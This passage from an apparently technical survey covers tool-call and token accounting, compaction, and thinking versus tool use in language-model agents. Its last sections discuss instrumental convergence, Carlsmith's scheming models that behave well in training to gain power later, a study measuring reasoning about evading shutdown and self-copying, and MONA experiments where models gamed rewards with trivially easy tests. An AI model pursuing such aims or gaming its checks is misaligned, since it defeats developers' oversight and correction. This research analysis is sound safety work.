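With a computing tool, a token penalty encourages the model to write a short program instead of a long calculation, while a call penalty encourages the opposite. With a lookup tool, thinking longer can't replace the call, so a heavy call penalty would encourage guessing. Yang and colleagues penalise only unnecessary searches, which reduces this risk if the judge can tell which searches are useful.

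### One setting, two lengths

A single setting can control both how much a model thinks and how many tool calls it makes. Claude's effort levels usually work this way, so a user who raises the effort level should expect more of both.

However, the number of tokens and the number of tool calls can still be controlled separately. A developer can set an OpenAI model to max effort and allow it only five built-in tool calls, so it can think at length but search little. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a developer can turn off the thinking before the first step and still let the model make as many calls as it needs. Training can also separate the two by penalizing tokens and calls differently. Developers have put both under one control because that is convenient, but interleaved thinking doesn't require it.

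### Tasks that outlast their transcripts

Compaction lets a response grow longer than the context window. When the context is nearly full, the model or another program summarises the history, and the model continues from the summary. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers can set the number of tokens at which compaction starts.

After compaction, the context no longer shows how long the task has been. Suppose an agent compacts its history whenever it reaches 180,000 tokens, and each summary is 5,000 tokens long. After three compactions, it finishes with 60,000 tokens in its context. Leaving out the summaries, it has gone through

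180,000 + 175,000 + 175,000 + 55,000 = 585,000 tokens

and the final context is only about a tenth of that. The accounting can go wrong too. If the compaction takes place on Anthropic's server in the middle of a turn, the earlier tokens still count against the task budget. If the developer's own program does it, the server has no record of what Claude spent before, so the program has to send the remaining budget with each request.

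A summary may leave out something the model needs later, so training for compaction helps. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5.3 combined further training with compaction to reduce the number of output tokens needed for each task.

*Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trains a model to summarise its own reasoning in steps. In "Fold" mode, the detailed reasoning is removed from the context and the model continues from the summaries. Supervised examples taught the model the format but couldn't guarantee complete summaries, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the whole attempt. If a summary omits an important result, later steps are likely to fail because the original reasoning is gone, which lowers the reward.

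*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) keeps the problem-solving model fixed and trains a separate summariser. The solver first continues from its full reasoning eight times, for up to 1,024 tokens each. These continuations are used to test the summaries, since a good summary should let the solver continue much as it would from the full text. This gives quicker feedback than waiting for a final answer, but it could miss a fact that only matters 20,000 tokens later.

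*SUMONE* (2026), which summarises the history of agents, measures how well hidden blocks of that history can be reconstructed from the summary. A language model judges how much of each block the reconstruction recovers (recall, r) and how much of the reconstruction is true to the original (precision, p). The reward for a summary S is

R(S) = mean of (r + p) over the hidden blocks − λ · |S| / L_max

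where |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the maximum length, and λ sets how much length costs. Without the length penalty, the best strategy would be to copy most of the history. But reconstruction is an imperfect test of usefulness, because an agent may never again need the details of a failed search.

### Steps, calls and the receipts test

The earlier formula for interaction length, N − 1 for a response with N steps, assumed one tool call per step. Many models can make parallel calls, which means that they write several calls in one step and then receive the results together. If step n contains cₙ calls, then

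number of calls = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

and the model still has only N − 1 chances to react to results before it finishes.

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models on 191 tasks in the same harness, with the same 27 tools. In one task, an audit of 32 receipts, these four models all succeeded:

| Model | How it read the receipts | Total calls | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Combined them into four sheets | 14 | 12 |
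| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 calls in two steps | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Parallel calls over four steps | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Four calls in each of eight steps | 85 | 58 |

Terra made more than three times as many calls as Sol but had fewer chances to use the results of earlier calls to choose later ones. When it requested 16 receipts at once, it couldn't use the first to decide how to read the second. This hardly matters with receipts, but it would matter if each call changed a company's records and the first one had gone wrong.

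Most of the tasks were routine, so the model had to apply given rules or standard methods. The other 43 needed more strategy, such as working out which holiday calendar the hours in a spreadsheet were based on. The average number of calls per step ranged from 0.92 to 2.07 on the routine tasks, but only from 0.92 to 1.22 on the strategy tasks. A model that makes one call at a time averages slightly below 1 because its last step contains no counted call.

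These are averages for six of the models on the 148 routine tasks. The number of steps follows from the other two figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calls | Calls per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 14.7 | 0.93 | 15.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2 | 14.9 | 1.09 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2 | 18.6 | 2.07 | 9.0 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5 | 32.9 | 2.04 | 16.1 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 83.8 | 21.1 | 0.92 | 22.9 |
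| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1 | 50.8 | 1.30 | 39.1 |

Astra and Terra solved the same number of tasks. Terra's responses were about a quarter longer than Astra's when measured in calls, but more than 40% shorter when measured in steps. Kimi-K3.1-Pro made over twice as many calls as Astra in about the same number of steps. The terms can also be misleading, since Liu and colleagues list tool calls under the heading "Steps" and use "generation round" for what this reference calls a step.

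On the strategy tasks, Terra's average fell from 2.07 to 1.16 calls per step, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 2.04 to 1.22. This is likely because a model can't make several calls at once if each one depends on the previous result.

Some calls also contribute nothing. Liu and colleagues built a graph of the evidence relevant to each task and credited each call that found a new piece of that evidence or helped a later call find one. In successful runs on the routine tasks, 81.8% of Astra's calls earned credit, compared with 37.1% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. The graph can miss useful exploration, so some of the uncredited calls may have helped.

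Token totals also depend on whether they include the history that the model reads again at every step, and the difference grows as a response gets longer. Liu and colleagues found that the number of steps predicts token use better than the number of calls does, a likely result given that their measure includes this history. MiniMax-M3's average of 21 million tokens per strategy task is largely reread history. Anthropic's security audit used 19,000 tokens of its task budget, but the total would be about 36,000 if the whole input of every request counted.

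### Work that the transcript hides

If a model writes a script that opens 200 web pages and prints the three that mention a certain company, the transcript may show only one call and a few lines of output. The model has read almost none of the pages and could not change its plan while the script ran. If the script edited 200 files instead, one call in the transcript would represent 200 changes.

The main transcript leaves out more of the work when a model uses subagents, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own context, that do part of a task and report back. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses about the same effort as max but speeds up the work with four subagents. If each subagent generates 50,000 tokens and makes 40 tool calls, the main transcript might contain only four requests and four short reports, while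 the other transcripts contain 200,000 tokens and 160 calls. If the subagents run at the same time, the user may wait little longer than for one.

The "think" tool, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 as a place to reason, distorts the count in the other direction. It neither fetches information nor changes anything, but a count of tool calls includes each use as an interaction. A count of thinking tokens misses the reasoning because it is in the tool call. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the tool raised the success rate from 0.783 to 0.812.

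### What a report of length should state

No single number describes the length of a response that calls tools. Six would cover most of what matters, and for Anthropic's security audit they are:

| Quantity | Security audit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 15,000 | How much the model wrote |
| Tool-result tokens | 4,000 | How much text came from outside |
| Steps | 3 | How often the model could change course |
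| Tool calls | 2 | How many operations it requested |
| Calls that changed something | 0 | How much it affected the world |
| Elapsed time | Not given | How long the task took |

Thinking tokens are best reported separately from other generated tokens, which is easy because Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs already count them. None of these numbers includes reasoning that produces no tokens. The totals should include text that compaction removed, work done by subagents and calls made by programs. The number of calls also depends on what counts as one. The audit's first call ran two commands, one to print a file and one to check for known vulnerabilities, so counting each command separately would give a total of three.

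The number of calls that changed something is probably the hardest measure to collect. The audit used a general command-line tool, which can read a file or delete it, so the harness would have to examine each command or compare the system before and after. This isn't necessary for a calculator, which never changes anything, or an email tool, which always does. Elapsed time is easy to record, but the record should separate the time the model spent generating from the time it spent waiting.

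## Whether more thinking can replace more tool calls

Whether more thinking can replace more tool calls depends mostly on what the tool does. Suppose a developer allows 50,000 tokens for a response. The model could use them all on one chain of thought, or on dozens of short thoughts with a tool call after each. If both gave equally good answers, longer thinking and more tool calls would be interchangeable in terms of performance, even though training algorithms and budgets can count them separately.

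### What each kind of tool supplies

Let c be the model's context and w the state of the world outside it. The three kinds of tool then differ as follows:

computing tool: result = f(c)

lookup tool: result = g(c, w)

acting tool: new w = h(c, w)

| Kind of tool | Example | What thinking can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Calculating a forecast in Python | Work out the same result, given enough tokens and no mistakes |
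| Lookup | Searching for last month's energy consumption | Recall the fact from training, or guess |
| Acting | Emailing the forecast to a colleague | Nothing |

Models can answer some factual questions from memory instead of using a lookup tool. Jin and colleagues' 7B model answered more than a quarter of factual questions correctly when trained without search, and the model in ReAct did slightly better on HotpotQA from memory than with Wikipedia.

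The same tool can do a computation in one call and a lookup in another. If a whole program is in the context, running its tests is a computation, because a careful reader could predict every result. If most of the files are missing from the context, the same command is a lookup.

Thinking can't replace a tool call whose purpose is to change something. It can still reduce the number of attempts, for instance if the model works out which form field to edit before it types anything.

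### What running code adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools widen the range of problems a model can solve. They define a model's empirical support as the set of responses y that it gives to a question x with at least some small probability ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new query with m random bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. A model with access to the oracle can simply ask. A model without it has to guess all m bits, so the probability of a response that contains the right output is

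q_text(y | x) = p_tool(y | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

If m is 20 and the model with the oracle succeeds half the time, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts. For a large enough m, the response is outside the text-only model's support.

However, this proof is about lookup tools, since the oracle's output doesn't follow from anything in the context. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised hash function, such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle compute itself with enough reasoning steps.

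The argument about token budgets applies better to computing tools. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Doing the same check in words, at ten tokens per number, would take 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of DeepSeek-V4. So for any fixed budget, there is a problem size at which the model can still write the program but can't carry out its steps in words.

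The argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but thinking can sometimes find a better algorithm. A loop could add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same sum in one line. The program is also short only if its data follow a rule or are already in a file. If the coefficients of a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns are arbitrary and not in a file, the model has to type a million numbers into Python before it can solve the system.

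In Lin and Xu's experiments on competition maths, the model with Python outperformed the text-only model on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The advantage extended to problems that depend more on insight than on calculation. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found higher pass@k and shorter reasoning with code, but results on geometry problems improved very little.

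Code might help simply because it is a more precise notation to think in. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 algorithmic tasks. The model either reasoned in words, wrote code and traced through it itself, or wrote code that a computer ran. Running the code improved accuracy by 31.6 percentage points over reasoning in words, while having the model trace it improved accuracy by only 0.15 points, so nearly all the benefit came from reliable execution.

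### The Deterministic Horizon

If the benefit comes from execution, it matters how many steps a model can execute correctly by itself. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with twelve models on eight kinds of task in which one uncorrected error spoils the result. In their main task, PermutationProbe, the model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, up to 60. The difficulty is in keeping track of the row, since a model can solve the puzzle by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.

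These are results for six of the models on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

| Model | Unaided (%) | Asked to think longer (%) | Told the number of swaps (%) | With a solver (%) | Horizon (swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 76.1 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 25.3 | 29.8 | 85.2 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 89.7 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 93.6 | 27 |
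| o3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 44.7 | 92.8 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 93.1 | 29 |

Across all twelve models, accuracy was 17–42% without the solver and 76–94% with it. The "deterministic horizon", the depth at which accuracy without the solver falls to 50%, ranged from 19 to 31 swaps. The solver also shortened responses, with GPT-4o averaging 312 tokens per puzzle instead of 1,847.

Guo and colleagues found similar gaps on tasks adapted from practical benchmarks. With a solver, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24.1% to 86.4% on software bugs, from 21.3% to 84.2% on website navigation and from 31.4% to 88.9% on database queries.

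The comparison favours the tool because the solver solves the whole puzzle. The model only has to copy the puzzle in and the answer out, and its remaining failures are mostly formatting and copying errors. Guo and colleagues accept that the gap is therefore an upper limit on the benefit of a tool. The gap can be much smaller when a model has to write its own programs. It was 11.5 points on hard maths problems for Cheng and colleagues' trained 30B model.

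### Is the limit architectural?

Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the architecture of current language models. These models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text, and the paper proposes that attention becomes more diffuse as a chain of reasoning grows. The chance of an error at step d would then rise steadily:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which attention remains usable. For GPT-4o, the fitted values are 0.02 for ε₀ and 0.001 for γ/L, so the error rate rises from about 2% to 5% by step 30. The chance of completing d steps without any error is then at most about

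exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

At a depth of 30, this gives 35%, and GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 34%. The close match is weak evidence for the theory, because Guo and colleagues fitted the two numbers to the same accuracy curve.

They also argue that neither habit nor too little reasoning explains the models' failures. Asking for longer reasoning added only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised its accuracy from 18.4% to 19.3%. The horizon did grow with model size, from 19–20 swaps for the 7B and 8B models to 28 for the 70B and 72B models.

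This shows a weakness in the tested models, but the case for a limit built into the architecture is much less convincing. By the paper's own estimate, one attention layer of a model the size of GPT-4o could represent about 18,425 bits, while the order of 16 items requires only about 44, so total capacity is not the problem. The paper instead proposes a bottleneck at each step, but it doesn't derive one from the architecture. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that the theory requires. The training experiment used one small model, and the trend with size comes from four models, where parameter count explains it equally well.

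The results for reasoning models also suggest that the horizon isn't fixed. o3-mini had the longest, at 31 swaps, ahead of the larger o3. Guo and colleagues suggest that its way of reasoning, perhaps a kind of search, extended its horizon, which would mean that better thinking can help a model track more swaps.

The formula also treats every error as final, whereas a model that checks its work can recover. Suppose checking caught four out of five errors in the GPT-4o example. The exponent at a depth of 30 would shrink from −1.05 to −0.21, and the chance of success would rise from 35% to 81%. Checking takes more tokens, and the experiment didn't measure this tradeoff, because it ran o3 and o3-mini only at medium effort, and asking a model to think longer is not the same as training it to use more thinking well. The newest model in the study also dates from November 2025.

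Forcing a model to keep thinking is not enough, because its accuracy can eventually fall. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, replaced the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "Wait". On the school maths problems of GSM8K, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but had dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Dividing the token budget among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer worked better. The models were small and had not learned to use the extra length, so these results show the effect of forcing models to continue more than the limits of models trained to think for longer.

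### More steps or longer thoughts on websites

The experiments above used problems whose answers could be worked out from the question. Shen and colleagues compared thinking with interaction on websites, where an agent has to find information and make changes. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on 62 randomly chosen tasks from WebArena, a collection of working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six.

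Some thinking was clearly useful. The agent completed 14.8% of the tasks when it chose actions without reasoning, and 23.8% when it reasoned briefly before each one. Shen and colleagues then tried three ways of spending more tokens:

- After the agent declared the task finished, they asked it to check again and let it continue acting.
- Before each action, they told it to wait and think again, up to four times.
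- At each step, they sampled three, five or seven possible actions and took the most common one.

Having the agent check again after finishing raised its success rate to at least 28%. With a similar amount of compute, longer thinking levelled off at about 26% and repeated sampling helped least, with both gaining less than 3%. The agent changed its decision in about 25% of cases when it checked again, but in only 15% when it had to think longer before an action, and most of those changes only reordered the subtasks.

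The differences are small in absolute terms. With 62 tasks, 23.8% is about 15 successes, 26% is about 16 and 28% is a little over 17. Checking more often didn't always help, and on map tasks the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

How much of the gain came from new information is also debatable. In one example, the agent was asked to change an address but stopped when it saw the desired address on the page. When asked to check again, it noticed that it still had to make the change and went to edit the address. It already had the facts it needed to notice this. Thinking again corrected the mistake, but only because the agent could still act. This suggests that thinking and interaction can depend on each other, which tends to be obscured when the two are compared.

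The agent also ran in an external loop, and only the last three pages stayed in its context. Gemma had not learned to reason at length between actions, so the result may underestimate the benefit of longer thinking for a model trained with interleaved thinking.

Shen and colleagues next trained the agent to use its steps better. With their method, TTI, the agent learns from successful attempts while the step limit rises from 10 to 30. They tested it on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 WebVoyager tasks, which use real websites.

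| Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Trained with a 10-step limit | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Trained with a 30-step limit | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| TTI, limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

A longer step limit alone hurt performance on WebVoyager. The agent with a fixed 30-step limit explored aimlessly and did worse than the untrained model. With TTI, the agent first learned to finish simple tasks and then to search more widely. When asked for the baking temperature in a well-reviewed apple pie recipe, it tried two unsuitable recipes before going back and finding one that met all the conditions.

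As TTI's agent learned during training to take more steps, it wrote less thinking at each one, which could lead to mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find a software project from 2022. It noted that its candidate was from 2021 but submitted it anyway. A little more thinking would have been enough for it to reject that project, and another search might have found the right one.

### Better results with more rounds, and with fewer

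Research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web, provide evidence on both sides. *MiroThinker* (2025), from MiroMind, describes an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls per question. To fit this work into a context window of 256K tokens, the agent keeps all its thoughts and calls but only the five latest tool results. After reinforcement learning, the 30B model interacted with its tools much more than its supervised version did and scored 8–10 points higher on average across four tests, including BrowseComp and GAIA.

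MiroMind attributes the gain to deeper interaction, but reinforcement learning also made the model's chains of thought longer. Some of that reasoning was repetitive, and some of the extra tool calls contributed little. Because reasoning and interaction both got longer, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The company's next report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), found that an agent could do better with fewer rounds of interaction. Across five tests, MiroThinker-1.7-mini did 16.7% better than the earlier MiroThinker-1.5 of the same size, with about 43% fewer rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it did 17.4% better with 61.6% fewer rounds. MiroMind credits a new training stage that taught the model to plan, reason and summarise better at each step.

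A system built on the larger MiroThinker-1.7 went further in the same direction. Its "local verifier" makes the agent consider and test alternatives before continuing down the most likely path. On 295 hard BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. Both changes are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because MiroMind selected questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed. An attempt ended after 300 rounds and could restart up to five times, so most of the 1,185 steps came from restarts. The report doesn't give token counts, and additional thinking may have replaced some of the steps.

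*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that making more calls eventually stopped helping. The benchmark has 621 questions that require combining several sources, with 77 tools for subjects such as medicine, finance and maps. For the open-weight model GLM-4.5, performance in three subject areas levelled off after about eight calls. Adding specialised tools improved results on maps and video but made them worse in medicine and finance. Choosing the wrong tool or using it incorrectly caused 22.4% of failures.

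### When thinking can save a call

These findings are compatible if some calls are necessary and others are wasted. Suppose a task requires K results that the model can't get by reasoning or from memory, and a fraction p of its calls each return one result it still needs. The model then has to make about K/p calls.

With K = 8 and p = 0.2, the task takes about 40 calls. If better planning raises p to 0.5, it takes 16. Even a perfect planner has to make eight calls, unless one call can return several of the results.

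In the first case, an agent that stops after 20 calls will benefit from more interaction. This may be what happened to MiroThinker 1.0 and the WebArena agent. An agent with a low p can also improve by thinking better, as MiroThinker-1.7-mini apparently did. It used 43% fewer rounds than its predecessor, so if both needed the same results, each round was about 1.75 times as productive. An agent that misreads the right pages or keeps using the wrong tool gains little from more calls, which could explain the plateau in *InfoMosaic-Bench*.

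More thinking can replace wasted lookups, but not necessary ones. With a computing tool, no call is necessary in principle, so thinking can replace every call until the calculation becomes too long or errors accumulate. With a tool that takes actions, the model needs a call for each change the task requires, and thinking can only prevent unnecessary or mistaken calls. In practice, longer reasoning and longer interaction can partly replace each other, to an extent that depends on the task and the model.

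### Tests on newer models

The effort settings on recent models are a convenient way to vary thinking, but they usually also change how models interact with tools. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) categorised agents' reasoning and actions at different effort levels. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already had, and more on retrieving information, interpreting it, checking it and recovering from errors. Training may encourage this link between thinking and interaction. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget covering both reasoning and the text of tool calls.

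*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) provides the best evidence that thinking can save calls. In episodes of five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.40 at low effort and all five at high effort. In a harder version of the test, the average rose from 1.25 to 4.90. Higher effort reduced failed searches, so Gemini used about as many tokens per completed task as it did at low effort. But even at high effort, neither Gemini nor Claude Sonnet 5 reliably found the most efficient way to recover from a problem.

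*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of conflicts between agents that use computers, limits every agent to 20 steps. Raising reasoning effort from low to high significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its steps. Across the ten models, those that reasoned more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.70), but this may be because weaker models need more reasoning to decide on an action. The comparison within each model is therefore better evidence about the effect of thinking.

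More thinking helped less in the mazes of *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), where agents had to discover what a switch does. Turning on extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes only from 27 to 30 out of 45. An agent that has never flipped the switch has no observation from which to infer its effect. Claude also thought less after a move that changed nothing, when it had more to explain, than after a move that made progress (a median of 234 tokens versus 579).

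Longer thinking can even make the tool call itself worse. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested agents that had two to four functions to choose from and found that accuracy did not rise steadily with the thinking budget. Agents that thought too long could break the required format or call functions that didn't exist.

None of these tests varies the amount of thinking and the number of tool calls independently on the same tasks. Developers could run such a test with existing controls, for example by trying an OpenAI model at several effort levels, each with several limits on built-in tool calls. If the account above is right, higher effort should help most when the limit is tight but still allows the necessary lookups. With a lower limit, the model would have to guess, however long it thought.

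## Whether a long response is long-horizon training

More thinking and more tool calls may teach a model different habits, even when they lead to equally good answers. The habit at issue is unwanted persistence with a goal, which a model might learn from long interaction, long reasoning, both or neither.

### The horizon argument

An agent might have to move a company's records to a new database and get a reward only if all the records arrive.

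1. Because the reward comes at the end, training strengthens early decisions that pay off much later, such as making a backup.
2. In a long task, something usually goes wrong. An export fails or a password expires. A model that finds another way to the same result earns more than one that gives up.
3. Some intermediate aims help with almost any long task, such as keeping access to the system, getting more permissions and avoiding interruption. Training may strengthen these too.
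4. A model that has learned all this on many tasks may also do it outside training, even when its goal is wrong or its user wants it to stop.

Researchers call the idea in step 3 instrumental convergence. In *MONA*, a blog post about a training method of that name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that rewarding outcomes over long time horizons increases the incentive for such intermediate aims.

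Step 4 is the weakest. The agent may keep returning to the database job only because the instructions are still in its context, and it might drop the job as soon as the instructions changed. It may also have learned many local habits, such as reading the log after a failed export, without any general tendency to hold on to goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares habits like these to a bond trader's rules of thumb, which work better than reasoning about every trade but would fail in another market. Carlsmith doesn't find this very reassuring, because people also rely heavily on habit and some still seek power.

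### What counts as an episode

Developers often treat one response from a language model as an episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the model then determines the episode's length, because the episode ends when the model writes its end marker. In a conventional reinforcement learning task, the environment usually determines when an episode ends.

Carlsmith calls a natural unit of this kind the "intuitive episode". His own argument uses the "incentivized episode", the period after an action over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can reflect anything that happens later. It is usually much shorter. If a developer counts the gold coins a model has collected after ten minutes and then resets the game, the period is at most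 ten minutes.

The model in the coin game might learn a within-episode goal, to get as many coins as possible in the ten minutes, or a beyond-episode goal, to get as many as possible over all time. Both can earn the same reward, so training might produce either. Training works against the beyond-episode goal only when it leads the model to give up coins during the episode for more coins afterward.

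Carlsmith is most concerned with beyond-episode goals because they can give a model a reason to behave well in training, so that developers don't change its goals and it can gain power later. He calls such a model a schemer. But within-episode goals can also be dangerous if the episode is long. A model that cares only about its reward over the next month would still have a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so would increase its reward within that month.

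The intuitive and incentivized episodes can differ. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the developer treats each day as an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training teaches the agent to give the points away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. In experiments from 2020 that Carlsmith describes, agents trained with policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes learned to give the points away. Treating each response as a separate episode is therefore probably safe with GRPO, but a developer should check.

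Carlsmith measures the episode in calendar time, but a model may track tokens or steps instead. He thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit the model learned in steps may not limit its goals in calendar time. Interleaved thinking widens the mismatch, because a slow tool adds time without adding many tokens.

Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and thinking about distant consequences. He describes part of this reasoning as especially speculative. The main argument against such goals, that training never directly pressures a model to have them, applies equally to month-long and five-minute episodes.

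### What interleaving might change

One possible view is that a long response counts as long-horizon training only if the model interacts with an environment. Thinking changes nothing outside the model, so 30,000 tokens of thinking amount to one long decision. The failed exports and expired passwords in the argument come from an environment, and interleaving tool calls with thinking matters because it exposes the model to more such problems.

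The best reply is that reasoning involves setbacks too. A model working on a proof may try a lemma, find that it is false and go back to the theorem, and the final reward reinforces this recovery. But training on proofs doesn't reward the model for keeping access to a server or avoiding interruption. Long reasoning could therefore teach a model to persist with a problem without teaching it the more worrying aims in step 3.

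A second view is that thinking trained on outcomes is already a search for means to an end. On this view, o1 had long-horizon training before it could call tools, and interleaving tool calls with thinking only added to what the search could use.

If this is right, one might expect more outcome training on reasoning to make a model more inclined towards instrumental aims. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check, as in maths and coding. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers included reasoning about such things as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

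| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0 |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell to less than half its starting value. This counts against the idea that outcome training steadily increases instrumental reasoning, but the exact rates are uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, though on 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If later versions thought for longer, they may have hit the limit before reaching the relevant part. The study also varied the amount of training, not the length of each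 rollout, so it can't show what longer thinking does.

Another reply is that the search ends once the model has solved the maths problem, after which the model has nothing left to protect or pursue.

A third, more practical view is that it hardly matters whether reasoning or tool calls are responsible, because once tool calls occur inside the chain of thought, a longer response usually contains more of both. The two do often increase together, as they tend to at higher effort settings and as they did when MiroMind trained its first research agent.

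But the two don't always rise together. When Shen and colleagues trained web agents with a rising step limit, the agents took more steps but did less thinking at each one. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen interaction either. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a search agent's average score on four tests from 47.4 to 51.3 while reducing its tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1. *LexiHorizon* (2026) found that rewarding the answer alone gave search agents little incentive to keep exploring, and added a bonus for tool calls in runs whose answers had earned some reward. So the third view describes a common pattern that a developer can change, not the cause of persistence.

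The remaining view is that only the span of consequences covered by the reward matters, not the number of calls or tokens. Suppose an agent changes the layout of a web shop with one call and 500 tokens, and the developer rewards it for sales over the next month. Its incentivized episode is a month. If another agent makes 200 calls in a sandbox that the developer scores and deletes after an hour, its episode is at most an hour. Carlsmith's definition of the episode fits this view, but he thinks the practice a model gets during a long episode may matter too.

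The best reply is that a model needs practice to learn persistence, and the web shop agent acts only once, so it can't recover from anything that happens during the month. The span determines which consequences affect the reward, but the model needs to make repeated decisions to learn how to pursue them. The span and the repeated decisions probably matter together.

### A training method with a short horizon

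MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how far back a reward reinforces earlier steps but leaves the task the same, so it is a useful test of these views. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model at step i to increase the total of present and future rewards:

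rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA drops the future rewards and adds an overseer's approval of the present step:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can take a long time to decide, but must not use what happened afterwards. The model being trained can still learn long plans, but only from judgements that each part looks sensible.

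In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward between 0 and 1 for being valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. The code earned another reward between 0 and 1 for the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. So the model could earn more reward by writing tests that were correct but too easy.

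Suppose both kinds of test score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the easy ones:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

With no discount, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests by 0.4. Under MONA, both options score 0.9 at the test-writing step, so the model gets no extra reward for making the tests easier.

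Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with MONA and ten with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second group learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the code trivial. These models earned more reward in training than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

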